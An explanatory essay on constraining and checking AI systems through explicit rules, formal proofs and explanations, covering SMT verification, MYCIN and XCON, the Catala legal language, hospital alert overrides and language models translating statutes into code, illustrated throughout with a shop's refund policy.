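# Explicit Rules, Proofs and Explanations in AI Systems That Must Be Constrained and Accountable

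## Rules, proofs and explanations: what each one is

Explicit rules, formal proofs and explanations are ways to constrain an AI system and let people check what it does. Programmers used all three long before today's AI. They matter again because most AI systems now rely on learned models, whose behaviour nobody has written down in a form people can read.

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. Its developers train it on examples. When it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") between its many small processing units, and over many rounds the mistakes become rarer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, because such models learn from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions". A shop could automate its refunds by training a model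 on several years of staff decisions. The model might imitate the staff well, but nobody could open it and find the line about prices, because it contains only numbers.

An explicit rule is a condition and its consequence, written in a form that a program can apply exactly and a person can read. The same shop could write a rule that allows an automatic refund if the purchase is at most 30 days old and costs at most $200, or if the goods are damaged. To lower the limit to $150, the shop would change one number. With the learned model, it would have to retrain the model and then test whether it follows the new limit.

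### Specifications, tests and proofs

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, against which people can check the system. Suppose the shop's accountant has drawn up a budget on the assumption that no automatic refund exceeds $200. That assumption becomes a specification once somebody states it precisely. A careful reader will see at once whether the shop's refund policy meets it, but a policy with hundreds of clauses is harder to check.

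The usual check is testing, which means running the system on some cases and looking at the results. The shop might try its rule on a thousand old receipts and see no refund above $200, but only because none of those customers returned something expensive and broken. In *The Humble Programmer*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1972) called testing a very effective way to show the presence of bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

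That is a little too strong, as Hillel Wayne, who writes about software verification, points out in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If the possible inputs are finite, a tester can try them all, which amounts to a proof. If the shop sells nothing above $10,000, prices everything in whole dollars and ignores purchases more than a year old, there are 10,000 × 366 × 2 = 7,320,000 cases, which an ordinary computer can test quickly. Trying every case becomes impractical if those limits are removed or a photograph of the goods is added as an input.

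Formal verification means proving by logic that a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. One common tool is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas with numbers and other data types can all be true together, and gives an example if they can. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) explains how to use such a solver for proofs. To check whether Y must follow from X, the user enters X together with the negation of Y. If no situation makes both true, Y follows.

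The refund policy as a formula is:

refund ⇔ (days ≤ 30 ∧ price ≤ 200) ∨ damaged

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ⇔ means "exactly when". The last of these is already a decision by whoever did the translating. The shop's sentence had only "if", and a strict logician could read it as permitting refunds on other grounds as well, in which case nothing at all would follow about their size. With "exactly when" settled, the query in Python looks like this:

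```
from cvc5.pythonic import *
days, price = Ints('days price')
damaged, refund = Bools('damaged refund')

s = SolverFor('QF_LIA')
s.add(days >= 0, price >= 0)
s.add(refund == Or(And(days <= 30, price <= 200), damaged))
s.add(refund)              # an automatic refund happens
s.add(Not(price <= 200))   # and it is above $200

print(s.check())
print(s.model())
```

The answer is `sat`, short for "satisfiable", and with it comes a set of values that makes every line true, for instance:

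```
[damaged = True, days = 10, price = 500, refund = True]
```

A different solver might produce $201, or a purchase from last year, and either would also be a valid counterexample. A customer who brings back broken goods worth $500 automatically gets a refund, so the accountant's assumption is false. The output doesn't determine what the shop should do. The damage clause may need a cap, or the shop may want to refund broken goods at any price, in which case the rule was right and the specification was wrong.

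If there had been no counterexample, the solver would have returned `unsat`. The shop can get that result by changing the last part of the policy to "damaged ∧ price ≤ 200". Every refund then requires a price of at most $200, but the query requires a price above $200, so no assignment of values satisfies both. This holds for every whole-number price and every age, including those nobody thought to test. Some solvers can also print the proof step by step, so that somebody else can check the result independently. A solver can also return `unknown`, which Barrett and colleagues attribute to problems that the solver's method cannot always decide and to limits on time or memory.

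An `unsat` result would have applied only to the formula. It would not have shown whether the software in the till implements that formula, whether the clerk who ticks "damaged" has looked at the goods, or whether "price" includes shipping. Wayne writes that "You prove conformance to specification", and specifications have bugs too. Wayne's example is a short program that finds the element before a given one in a list. Wayne's specification for it was false for certain lists on which the program behaved properly, and Wayne noticed this only while checking the article for errors.

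### Soundness and completeness

A checker is sound if it never accepts what is false or forbidden, and complete if it accepts everything that is true or permitted. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, illustrates this with credit cards. A bank's fraud check is incomplete if it blocks a traveller's legitimate purchase and unsound if it lets a thief's purchase through. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a bank that refuses every payment is sound. The labels also depend on what counts as a violation. For a customer who regards the card as a means of paying, the wrongly blocked purchase is the violation, so the two labels are swapped.

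For a rule about three known facts, such as the refund rule, a checker can easily be both sound and free of false alarms. Meyer cites Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, which rules out such a checker for most interesting questions about what programs in general will do. Designers then usually keep soundness and accept some false alarms, but not many, because users who have to dig through spurious warnings stop using the tool. In the list example, Wayne got one such warning from the verification tool Dafny, which flagged an error that could arise only if the list was empty, at a point where it could not be empty.

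In this strict sense soundness is all or nothing, but some people who build systems with a learned part would like to measure it on a scale. At a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in November 2025, Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services proposed counting soundness in "nines", as cloud providers do with reliability, so "five nines" would mean 99.999% sound. Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen summarise the talk in their report on the seminar, *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*. Anyone using such a figure needs to specify what it is a percentage of. Suppose a checker receives a million refund requests, 100 of them forbidden, and lets 10 of the 100 through but otherwise makes no mistakes. Then 99.999% of the refunds it accepts are legitimate, but it stops 90% of the forbidden requests.

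### Constraining, proving and explaining

A rule constrains what a system does. A proof establishes that a constraint holds. An explanation gives someone the reasons for a decision. A system can have any of the three without the others, although they are easy to confuse in the refund policy because they are so closely connected there.

Before the shop ran the solver, it had only a rule. Its till applied the formula exactly but printed "declined" without a reason, and the accountant was wrong about the formula's consequences despite being able to read it.

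A system can provide an explanation without a rule or a proof. For example, a learned model might decide refunds while a second program, which sees only the model's inputs and outputs, prints "refused because the purchase is 45 days old". This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it after the decision. It is faithful only if the age of the purchase caused the refusal. Even a faithful explanation does not prevent the model from approving the next 45-day-old purchase. There is also little evidence on whether such explanations help the people who receive them. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviewed 273 studies that use rules, decision trees, logic and similar devices to explain or constrain neural networks, and found few experiments with human subjects.

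An explicit rule makes explanation much easier, which is probably why people confuse the two. The program can record its derivation, the chain of rules and facts that led to its conclusion. For example, the goods are damaged and damaged goods qualify for a refund, so the refund is approved. This shows a customer why the request succeeded, but it doesn't include the shop's reasons for setting the limit at $200 and not $300, so the customer would have to ask the shop for those.

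A system can also have a proof without an explicit rule or an explanation, which is the least familiar case. Suppose an engineer analyses the learned refund model and proves that it never approves more than $1,000. No part of the running system applies a $1,000 rule; the figure appears only in the specification. The proof also doesn't show why the model refused a customer an $80 refund. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematics, is a similar case. A neural network proposes steps, and the proof language Lean guarantees that the finished proof is correct. But according to *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), the system cannot explain why it proposes a particular lemma (an intermediate statement used to prove the result).

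Cryptographers even design some proofs to explain nothing. *zk-Agreements* (2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof as one that convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. The shop could use one to show a customer that a refusal followed from a policy it had fixed in advance, without revealing the policy. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) examines a protocol in which an authority publishes such proofs about its decisions in a permanent log. In the original design, anyone subject to a decision could falsely accuse the authority of misbehaviour, a flaw unrelated to the arithmetic.

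A system is inspectable if an outsider can find out and check how it reached a decision. Someone is accountable for that decision if they must justify it to others, who can judge it and impose consequences.

### Neurosymbolic AI and the RAIL principles

Researchers call a system neurosymbolic if it combines a learned model with explicit rules or logical reasoning. The shop's system would be neurosymbolic if an image classifier judged from a customer's photograph whether the goods were damaged, and the refund rule then used the result to determine the refund.

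*Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) notes that the field has no generally accepted formal definition and proposes one that shows how the two halves fit together. The system multiplies a logic function by a belief function and adds up the products over all possible situations. Suppose a purchase cost $500 and the classifier puts the chance of damage at 0.9. Under the original policy, a refund is due if the goods are damaged (logic value 1) and not otherwise (logic value 0), so the sum is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. For a $150 purchase from last week, a refund is due either way, so the sum is 1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. The program applies the rule exactly in both cases, but in the $500 case the conclusion is only as reliable as the classifier's estimate from a photograph.

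Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "neurosymbolic". Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, count a system only when symbolic structures with well-defined meanings take a direct part in learning or inference. Chiatti and colleagues accept any computer program as the symbolic half, so a language model that writes and runs Python code qualifies. Their paper, which grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar of 23 researchers, describes systems by four principles: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning (RAIL). Each principle is a scale, and a system can be at a different point on each.

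| Principle | From | To | The refund shop with a photo classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Implicit patterns in a network | Formal logic | Implicit for the photograph, formal for the policy |
| Assurances | No guarantee without outside validation | Requirements built into the design and verified | A provable $200 cap, once the shop repairs the rule; none on the verdict of damage |
| Interfacing | The network's internal numbers | Symbols with exact meanings | Staff can read and edit the rule; the classifier gives only a score |
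| Learning | None, or from data alone | Continual, with the system's stated knowledge changing too | The classifier learns from data; the rule does not learn |

Some arrangements between the ends of the assurances scale are weaker than guarantees but easy to mistake for them. For example, developers can penalize violations of a requirement during training, which makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. They can also verify a particular property after training ("ex-post"), as the engineer did with the $1,000 limit.

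Chiatti and colleagues offer RAIL as an evaluation standard, but its scales are qualitative, and two engineers could rate the same product differently. As a description, it does show that users can add new rules or lemmas to systems such as AlphaProof fairly easily but learn very little about why the network made its choices. Chiatti and colleagues also observe that engineers in industry have already spent years wrapping learned components in hand-written "glue code" that combines their outputs and enforces the product's logic. The reasoning in that code is explicit but usually informal. Nobody can guarantee how the whole product will behave, and assurances remain the hardest of the four principles for such products to meet.

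## Expert systems and other rule-based programs

In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers tried to build whole systems out of explicit rules. They called the most ambitious ones expert systems, because they wanted the programs to match a specialist in some narrow field. One of the best known was MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes its design. A knowledge base (or rule base) holds the rules and general facts about the subject, and the program also stores what it has learned about the current case. A separate program, the inference engine, applies the rules to the facts, so an expert can add or change a rule without changing the engine.

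The engine can work in two directions. Suppose the refund shop has these two rules:

1. If the goods are damaged, a refund is due.
2. If a refund is due and the customer paid by card, credit the card.

Forward chaining starts from the facts. The clerk enters "damaged" and "paid by card". Rule 1 applies, so the engine adds "a refund is due" to its store of facts. Rule 2 now applies, so the engine credits the card.

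Backward chaining starts from a goal. To find out whether to credit the card, the engine looks for a rule with that conclusion and finds Rule 2. Rule 2 requires that a refund be due, so that becomes the new goal and leads to Rule 1. Rule 1 depends on whether the goods are damaged. No rule can determine that, so the program asks the clerk.

Forward and backward chaining reach the same conclusion here. Forward chaining suits tasks where all the data are available at the start, while backward chaining suits consultations because the program requests only the facts its current goal requires.

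### A consultation with MYCIN

MYCIN worked mainly backward. Each of its rules had a "certainty factor", a number for how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely held. Rule 009, for example, gave a certainty of 0.8 that a bacterium is *Neisseria* if it is round and "gram-negative" (a result of a standard staining test).

Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce part of a consultation in which MYCIN was trying to identify an organism from a blood culture. By the fifteenth question, its chain of goals looked like this:

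```
Which organism is it?                    Rule 003 needs its category
  Which category is it in?               Rule 037 needs four facts
    gram-negative?                       yes (doctor, question 11)
    rod-shaped?                          yes
    grows with or without oxygen?        yes (Rule 027, certainty 0.8)
    caught outside the hospital?         no rule for this: ask the doctor
```

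The doctor could answer the question or type WHY to have MYCIN print Rule 037, with the three conditions it had already established and the one still open. If all four held, the organism probably belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. If the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved one level up the chain of rules and printed Rule 003, which uses the organism's family to identify it.

The doctor could type HOW to move down the chain of reasoning. For the oxygen condition, MYCIN displayed Rule 027 and its certainty of 0.8. For the gram stain, it showed that the doctor had supplied the answer in question 11.

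These answers came from a record of every goal, every rule tried and whether it succeeded, so they were faithful explanations of the program's steps. The doctor could also see where doubt came in. If the infection came from outside the hospital, MYCIN would multiply the certainty of the weakest condition (0.8) by the rule's own certainty (also 0.8), and the rule would support its conclusion with a certainty of only 0.64.

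### Good advice that doctors did not use

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. Seven Stanford doctors and a medical student prescribed treatment from written summaries of the cases. They had no time limit and could consult any textbooks. The researchers ran MYCIN on the same summaries and included in the comparison the treatment each patient had actually received.

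Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most specialists accepted the prescription (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
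|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the highest-rated faculty member by only two ratings out of 80 across ten cases. The result is good evidence that it prescribed about as well as specialists, and only weak evidence that it did better. Even the best score was only 65%, partly because the specialists disagreed with one another. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight specialists. The other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

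Doctors never used MYCIN routinely. Its developers explain why in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. Most physicians were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A session could take 30 minutes to an hour when the machine was busy. The developers had also lost interest in a clinical trial and wanted to address the design's weaknesses in a new system.

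That system, ONCOCIN, helped doctors manage chemotherapy, and a Stanford clinic began to use it in May 1981. A session took five to seven minutes and replaced a form that doctors filled in by hand. In a survey by the same team, physicians ranked the ability to explain its reasoning as the most important requirement for an advice program, but MYCIN had that ability, so explanation alone clearly wasn't enough.

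### XCON and the cost of maintenance

XCON entered daily use more easily, because it removed a bottleneck at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold computers as collections of parts, and customers often ordered parts that didn't work together or left out essential ones, so technical editors had to check each order. DEC had tried and failed to automate this work before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built XCON, originally called R1. The program chained forward from the order to a complete layout of the machine.

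Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon* reports that the system had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy. *Technology*, a Time article from the period, put the savings at $25 million a year.

In *R1 And Beyond*, Polit, a DEC employee, thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC took over R1 in 1980, when the program had about 750 rules. The engineers who had to maintain it did not know the language it was written in, and they needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage alone. DEC later set up a training programme for such staff, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

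XCON had 2,500 rules when Polit described it and later grew to about 6,200, roughly half of which changed every year. DEC eventually developed a new rule language to make the changes easier. Readable rules helped, but a person who changes one rule also has to know which others depend on it.

### Getting the knowledge, and running out of it

Maintenance was hard partly because of the knowledge acquisition problem, which also slowed the first version of every expert system. Somebody had to get the knowledge out of the experts, who could often make a good decision more easily than they could state a rule for it. At Stanford, the specialists proposed rules in meetings, and Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, quickly showed them on a working prototype what those rules would do so that they could correct them. This worked well, but it depended on the specialists' time, and two of them were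 leaving Stanford just when MYCIN needed rules for more kinds of infection.

The second problem is that rules fail outside the cases their authors foresaw. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) note in *Expert Systems Perils Promise*, a review of actual projects, that programs which reasoned from first principles were usually too slow for large real problems. Practical systems relied on knowledge that experts had stated and on ready-made tactics, so they had no deeper knowledge to use when a case fell outside those.

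MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can permanently discolour growing teeth, but the rule contained only the age and the drug, not this reason. A doctor who knows the reason might still give tetracycline to a child with a deadly infection and no alternative treatment. MYCIN could not work out when to make that exception, and its WHY command could not supply the reason for the rule. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, by the MYCIN developer William Clancey, argues more generally that such rules compress an underlying model of disease, and that people need this model to justify the rules or modify them safely.

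An expert system's knowledge can also go out of date. Within five years of the end of active work on MYCIN, new antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections. The old rules still ran, and a user could not tell from their certainty factors that better drugs existed.

### Law written as code

Both problems are smaller where written rules already exist and define the correct answer. Tax law determines how much tax a person owes, whereas a doctor's rule is an attempt to describe what works. This is a large part of why governments still use rule-based programs to calculate taxes and decide who is eligible for benefits. These programs must also treat identical cases identically and let officials change a rate on a given date.

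Programmers can still get the law wrong. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) point out in *Catala* that the French tax authority computed income tax with 80,000 lines of code in its own private language, which only a handful of experts could audit. In the United States, a programming error during the Covid-19 pandemic left nearly a million people with the wrong relief payment or none. The French army's faulty payroll software made wrong payments for years, and some families later had to repay large sums.

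Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala, a programming language for law, to narrow the gap between statutes and code. Its central feature deals with the order in which legislators write rules and exceptions. A statute usually gives a general rule first and adds exceptions afterward, sometimes several pages on, whereas programmers usually put the special cases first.

Section 121 of the US tax code is their main example. People who sell their home need not pay tax on the gain if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph caps the untaxed gain at $250,000. Another raises the cap to $500,000 for married couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions. In slightly simplified Catala, the caps look like this:

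```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000

exception definition gain_cap
  under condition couple_qualifies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

In practice, the programmer puts each piece of code directly under the paragraph of law it translates. When the program runs, it determines the cap as follows:

- It checks all the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, its value is the answer.
- If no exception applies, the program uses the general rule, provided that rule's own conditions hold.
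- If two or more exceptions apply and neither has priority over the other, the program stops and reports a conflict.

On a gain of $400,000, a single seller would be taxed on $150,000 and a qualifying couple on nothing. If the programmer left out the word "exception", both definitions would apply to the couple, and Catala would stop with an error rather than silently choose one. Such a conflict can come from a programming mistake or a contradiction in the law. If the law is contradictory, someone with legal authority has to decide what it should mean.

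Writing the code also forces people to settle details that readers of the statute may pass over. Catala has no built-in "year" because years differ in length, so the programmer has to follow a tax regulation and write two years as 730 days. The periods of ownership and residence need not overlap, so the program keeps a separate list of dates for each.

This is slow work. Lawyers and programmers needed four two-hour sessions to translate about 15% of Section 121. Merigoux and colleagues also proved that the most delicate step of Catala's compiler, which turns Catala into an ordinary programming language, preserves the program's meaning. That proof doesn't establish that the Catala text matches the statute. They rely on lawyers to check this by reading the code, but their evidence that lawyers can do so is weak. They showed 18 law students a Catala translation of part of Section 121 with a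 deliberately reversed comparison sign. After a short discussion, seven students said they could certify the code, but five of those seven had not spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues call this result very encouraging after a two-hour introduction.

The team then translated the whole French family benefits calculation, which took about 1,500 lines including the text of the law. They report that this uncovered a bug in the official implementation. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) says instead that the Catala program matched the official simulator and that the rule was missing from OpenFisca, an open-source model of taxes and benefits. Bae also mentions later work on French housing benefits, where translating the law into Catala exposed many small choices of interpretation that the text had left to programmers.

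Other researchers have since automated part of the search for such problems. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that generates test cases for Catala programs by combining ordinary runs with symbolic reasoning about which inputs would make the program take a different path. The tool can find cases where two exceptions contradict each other or where the law provides no answer.

### Alerts in hospitals

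Rule-based programs eventually became routine in medicine, though most were simpler than MYCIN. A hospital's record system checks each prescription against rules about doses, allergies and drug combinations, and displays an alert if a rule applies. The doctor doesn't have to open a separate program or retype the patient's data, which removes two of the obstacles MYCIN faced.

Doctors dismiss a large share of these alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites earlier research in which they overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. More recent studies of particular alerts vary widely:

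| Alert | What clinicians did |
|---|---|
| Painkillers that may not suit a patient's genes, 2020–2024 | Overrode 882 of 2,361 (37%) |
| High blood pressure in patients with kidney disease | Overrode 742 of 1,243 (59.6%) |

The painkiller figures come from *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, which also shows that override rates varied widely by setting. Emergency doctors overrode 4% of the alerts, while family and internal medicine doctors overrode 52%.

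An override doesn't always mean the doctor ignored good advice. In the blood pressure study, *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, the most common reason was that the clinician planned to repeat the measurement. Sometimes the rule itself is poor. One hospital in the 2025 review showed doctors an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later check found 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder for doctors admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record, because its conditions did not distinguish the two situations.

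When a checker raises too many false alarms, doctors start to dismiss the important alerts too. Hospitals can respond by making some alerts impossible to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study of one hospital, compared three alert levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. These figures don't show whether the alerts were correct, since a mandatory alert based on a bad rule would stop prescriptions just as often. The study recommends mandatory alerts for drugs that a patient must not have, and reminders for low-risk problems.

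### Language models as authors of rules

Large language models offer a new way to address the knowledge acquisition problem, since they can read a statute and turn it into code in minutes. In most approaches, the model writes a program, which then decides the cases.

*Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) requires a model to express each provision using a fixed set of Python structures for rules, conditions and cross-references, which keeps the links between provisions visible.

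Early results were mixed. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) cites a study in which evaluators judged 60% of GPT-4's structured versions of legislation to be as good as or better than manual ones. GPT-4 is now an old model. Even with a newer one, the comparison could miss errors, because the evaluators and the people who wrote the manual versions may share the same misreading of the law.

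Bae's November 2026 study avoids this by checking rules against what happened in practice. Korean law gives benefits to small and medium-sized firms, and listed companies state in their annual reports whether they qualify. Bae collected 10,901 such statements for 2015–2023 and first tested a hand-written rule, which agreed with 89.1% of them. Most of the sampled disagreements seemed to come from missing facts, such as who owned the firm, and fewer from misreading the law.

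When Korea changed its size limits in 2015, an easily overlooked transitional clause let existing small firms keep their status until March 2018. For 2015–2017, a rule without that clause agreed with the companies' statements 83–86% of the time. Adding the clause and a limit of one grace period per firm raised agreement to 89–90%.

Bae then had four language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, write the rule from different selections of the law. The main comparison was between a fixed list of the main articles and a fuller selection that added linked provisions and transitional clauses. Neither selection was better across all four models. For three models, the fuller selection looked more useful when Bae graded the results against the hand-written rule than against the companies' statements. A developer who tested only against a colleague's reading of the law would therefore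 have overestimated the benefit.

Evidence on maintenance is less encouraging. Bae cites a 2025 study in which language models updated German statutes using the text of an amendment and got a single step exactly right only half the time. In another study, nine models tended to apply the newer version of Chinese civil law even to cases that the older version governed. Newer models may do better on both tasks, but a rule base needs the right version for each date, and code based on the wrong version can look correct.

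Some questions have no settled answer for a model to find. The Korean transitional clause doesn't make clear whether firms could claim a further three-year grace period after March 2018, and Bae found no court decision or official guidance on the point. Where the two readings gave different results, the companies' statements fitted the stricter one in 130 cases and the more generous one in 59. Whoever writes the program, human or model, has to choose a reading, and that choice determines whether some firms keep or lose their benefits.

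## When a requirement needs an explicit rule

Writing rules and keeping them up to date is expensive, as DEC found with XCON, and language models can now follow instructions in ordinary English. A company might therefore skip the rules and simply tell a model what it wants. The usual argument against relying on this for everything goes as follows:

1. Some requirements must hold in every case.
2. A learned model meets a requirement only with some probability.
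3. If people can state the requirement exactly, a program can check every case.
4. Requirements that are exact and must always hold therefore need an explicit part.

The argument is mostly right, but its premises cover less than they seem to.

### Which requirements allow no exceptions

People say "never" about many things they would tolerate occasionally. If the refund shop's model once approves a $230 refund when the limit is $200, the shop loses $30. Human clerks make such mistakes too, and shops handle them by auditing the till and correcting the errors they find.

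A requirement should hold in every case when a single violation does irreversible harm, or when each person affected has a claim of their own. A tax office can't answer an overcharged taxpayer by pointing out that 99.9% of its bills were right. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026), a paper on certified correctness, makes the general point that accuracy describes a whole set of outputs, so even a very high figure doesn't show whether a particular output is correct.

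Volume also matters. A clerk who handles 20 refunds a day and gets one in a thousand wrong makes a mistake about every ten weeks, while a model with the same error rate makes a thousand mistakes in a million requests.

### What a small error rate adds up to

Suppose a model performs a task of n steps and gets each step wrong with probability p. If the errors are independent, the model gets every step right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% and 1,000 steps, that probability is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an error rate of about 0.001%.

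People often quote the 37% figure as though it settled the matter. It depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Arrangement (average error 0.1% per step) | Chance that all 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no review | 37% |
| A reviewer catches and corrects 90% of errors | 90% |
| The model makes three independent attempts and the majority wins | 99.7% |
| A perfect checker finds each error and allows one retry | 99.9% |
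| All errors fall in 1% of runs, where a tenth of the steps go wrong | 99% |

Correlated errors, as in the last row, make a flawless run much more likely. But the average is still one error per run, so the rare bad run contains about 100. A shop might prefer scattered errors because each costs little, or an occasional bad run because someone will notice it.

Correlated errors also weaken review. If the reviewer is a copy of the same model and misreads the policy in the same way, it may catch nothing, and the figure falls back to 37%. Asking the same question three times doesn't help either if the model gives the same wrong answer each time. The perfect checker, by contrast, rejects the retry if it fails too and the task stops, so the remaining 0.1% are unfinished tasks, not forbidden refunds.

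All these figures assume ordinary inputs. A customer who finds a story that reliably gets the model to pay $500 will use it again, and for that customer the error rate may be close to 100%.

The error rate is also hard to measure. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without an error, its developers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases, because a model with a 0.1% error rate would pass them all only 5% of the time. Supporting a claim of one in a million takes about three million such tests. The result also applies only to cases like those in the test. Kong and colleagues report that SATNet, a neural network designed for logical puzzles, solved 98.3% of Sudoku puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in, like those it had trained on. It solved only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34 digits filled in, although the rules were the same.

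The second premise has exceptions. Engineers can sometimes prove that a particular network never exceeds a limit. They can also build a limit into its structure, for instance with a final step that replaces any refund above $200 with $200. Kong and colleagues accept that such built-in constraints are enough for simple numerical limits, but not for puzzles whose parts all restrict one another. Both the proof and the built-in limit still require someone to write down the exact figure. The premise therefore concerns models that have only been trained and tested.

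### How well models apply written rules

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 6,232 rule-following tasks drawn from US federal tax law, airline baggage policies, state housing law and immigration appeals. ("Deontic" means concerned with obligation, permission and prohibition.) Each task supplies the relevant rules and the facts of a case. The model either answers directly or translates the rules and facts into Prolog for a separate program to run. Prolog is a logic programming language that chains backward from a question, much as MYCIN did.

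Dou and colleagues tested eight general-purpose models on a small set of hard cases from each area, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best scores were:

| Task | Hard cases | Best direct answer | Best result by writing Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed, in dollars | 35 | 41.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 44.4 (o3) |
| Baggage fees, in dollars | 80 | 37.8 (o3) | 90.8 (o3) |
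| Tax law, true or false | 30 | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 52.7 (Kimi K2) |
| Immigration appeals, accepted or dismissed | 28 | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) | 65.9 (GPT-5.1) |
| Housing law, yes or no | 78 | 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) |

The dollar scores are percentages of answers correct to within a dollar. The others are macro-F1 scores, which give equal weight to both possible answers. Random guessing on an evenly split set would score about 50, so the housing results are very poor, but these questions were chosen for their difficulty.

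The samples are also small. The 44.4% result for tax owed has a 95% confidence interval from about 29% to 60%, so its lead over direct answering could be due to chance. The advantage for baggage fees is far too large for chance to explain.

These scores understate what AI can do now, because the newest model tested, GPT-5.2, appeared in December 2025 and current models are considerably stronger. The pattern of mistakes may last longer than the scores. In the cases that three OpenAI models failed at every attempt, over 90% of the housing law failures came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the models often picked the right rule but entered the wrong facts, such as a person's filing status. With baggage fees, they mostly got the arithmetic or thresholds wrong.

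This matters for the third premise because Prolog runs every program exactly, including the wrong ones. In DeonticBench the model writes a new program for each case, so each answer depends on a translation that nobody has reviewed, whereas the refund shop writes its rule once, has people check it, and applies it to a million requests. Writing Prolog did make some failures visible, because a developer can see when a program doesn't run and send the case to a person. But a large share of the errors came from programs that ran and returned the wrong answer.

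Dou and colleagues trained a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on such tasks to write these programs. Its best score on hard baggage cases rose from 16% to 60%, but its accuracy on tax owed stayed below 10%.

### Rules, standards and vehicles in the park

The third premise applies only where people can state the requirement exactly. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards on roughly this basis. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because the lawmaker decided in advance what counts as a violation. "Drive at a speed reasonable for the conditions" is a standard, which leaves much of that decision to whoever applies it. A rule is easier to predict and check, but a fixed limit also penalizes some safe drivers on empty roads and permits some dangerous ones in fog.

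In the refund shop, "No automatic refund above $200" is a rule, and "Treat upset customers sensibly" is a standard. The standard is hard to turn into a rule. A program could offer a $20 voucher to anyone who writes in capital letters, but some customers always write in capitals, and some very upset people are extremely polite. A language model will usually do better because it can take account of the content of the message.

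Even a rule that looks exact can be unclear in some cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example in 1958 of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park (reprinted in Harvard University's *Legal Theory*). Hart says the rule plainly forbids a car, then asks whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He describes general words as having a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases.

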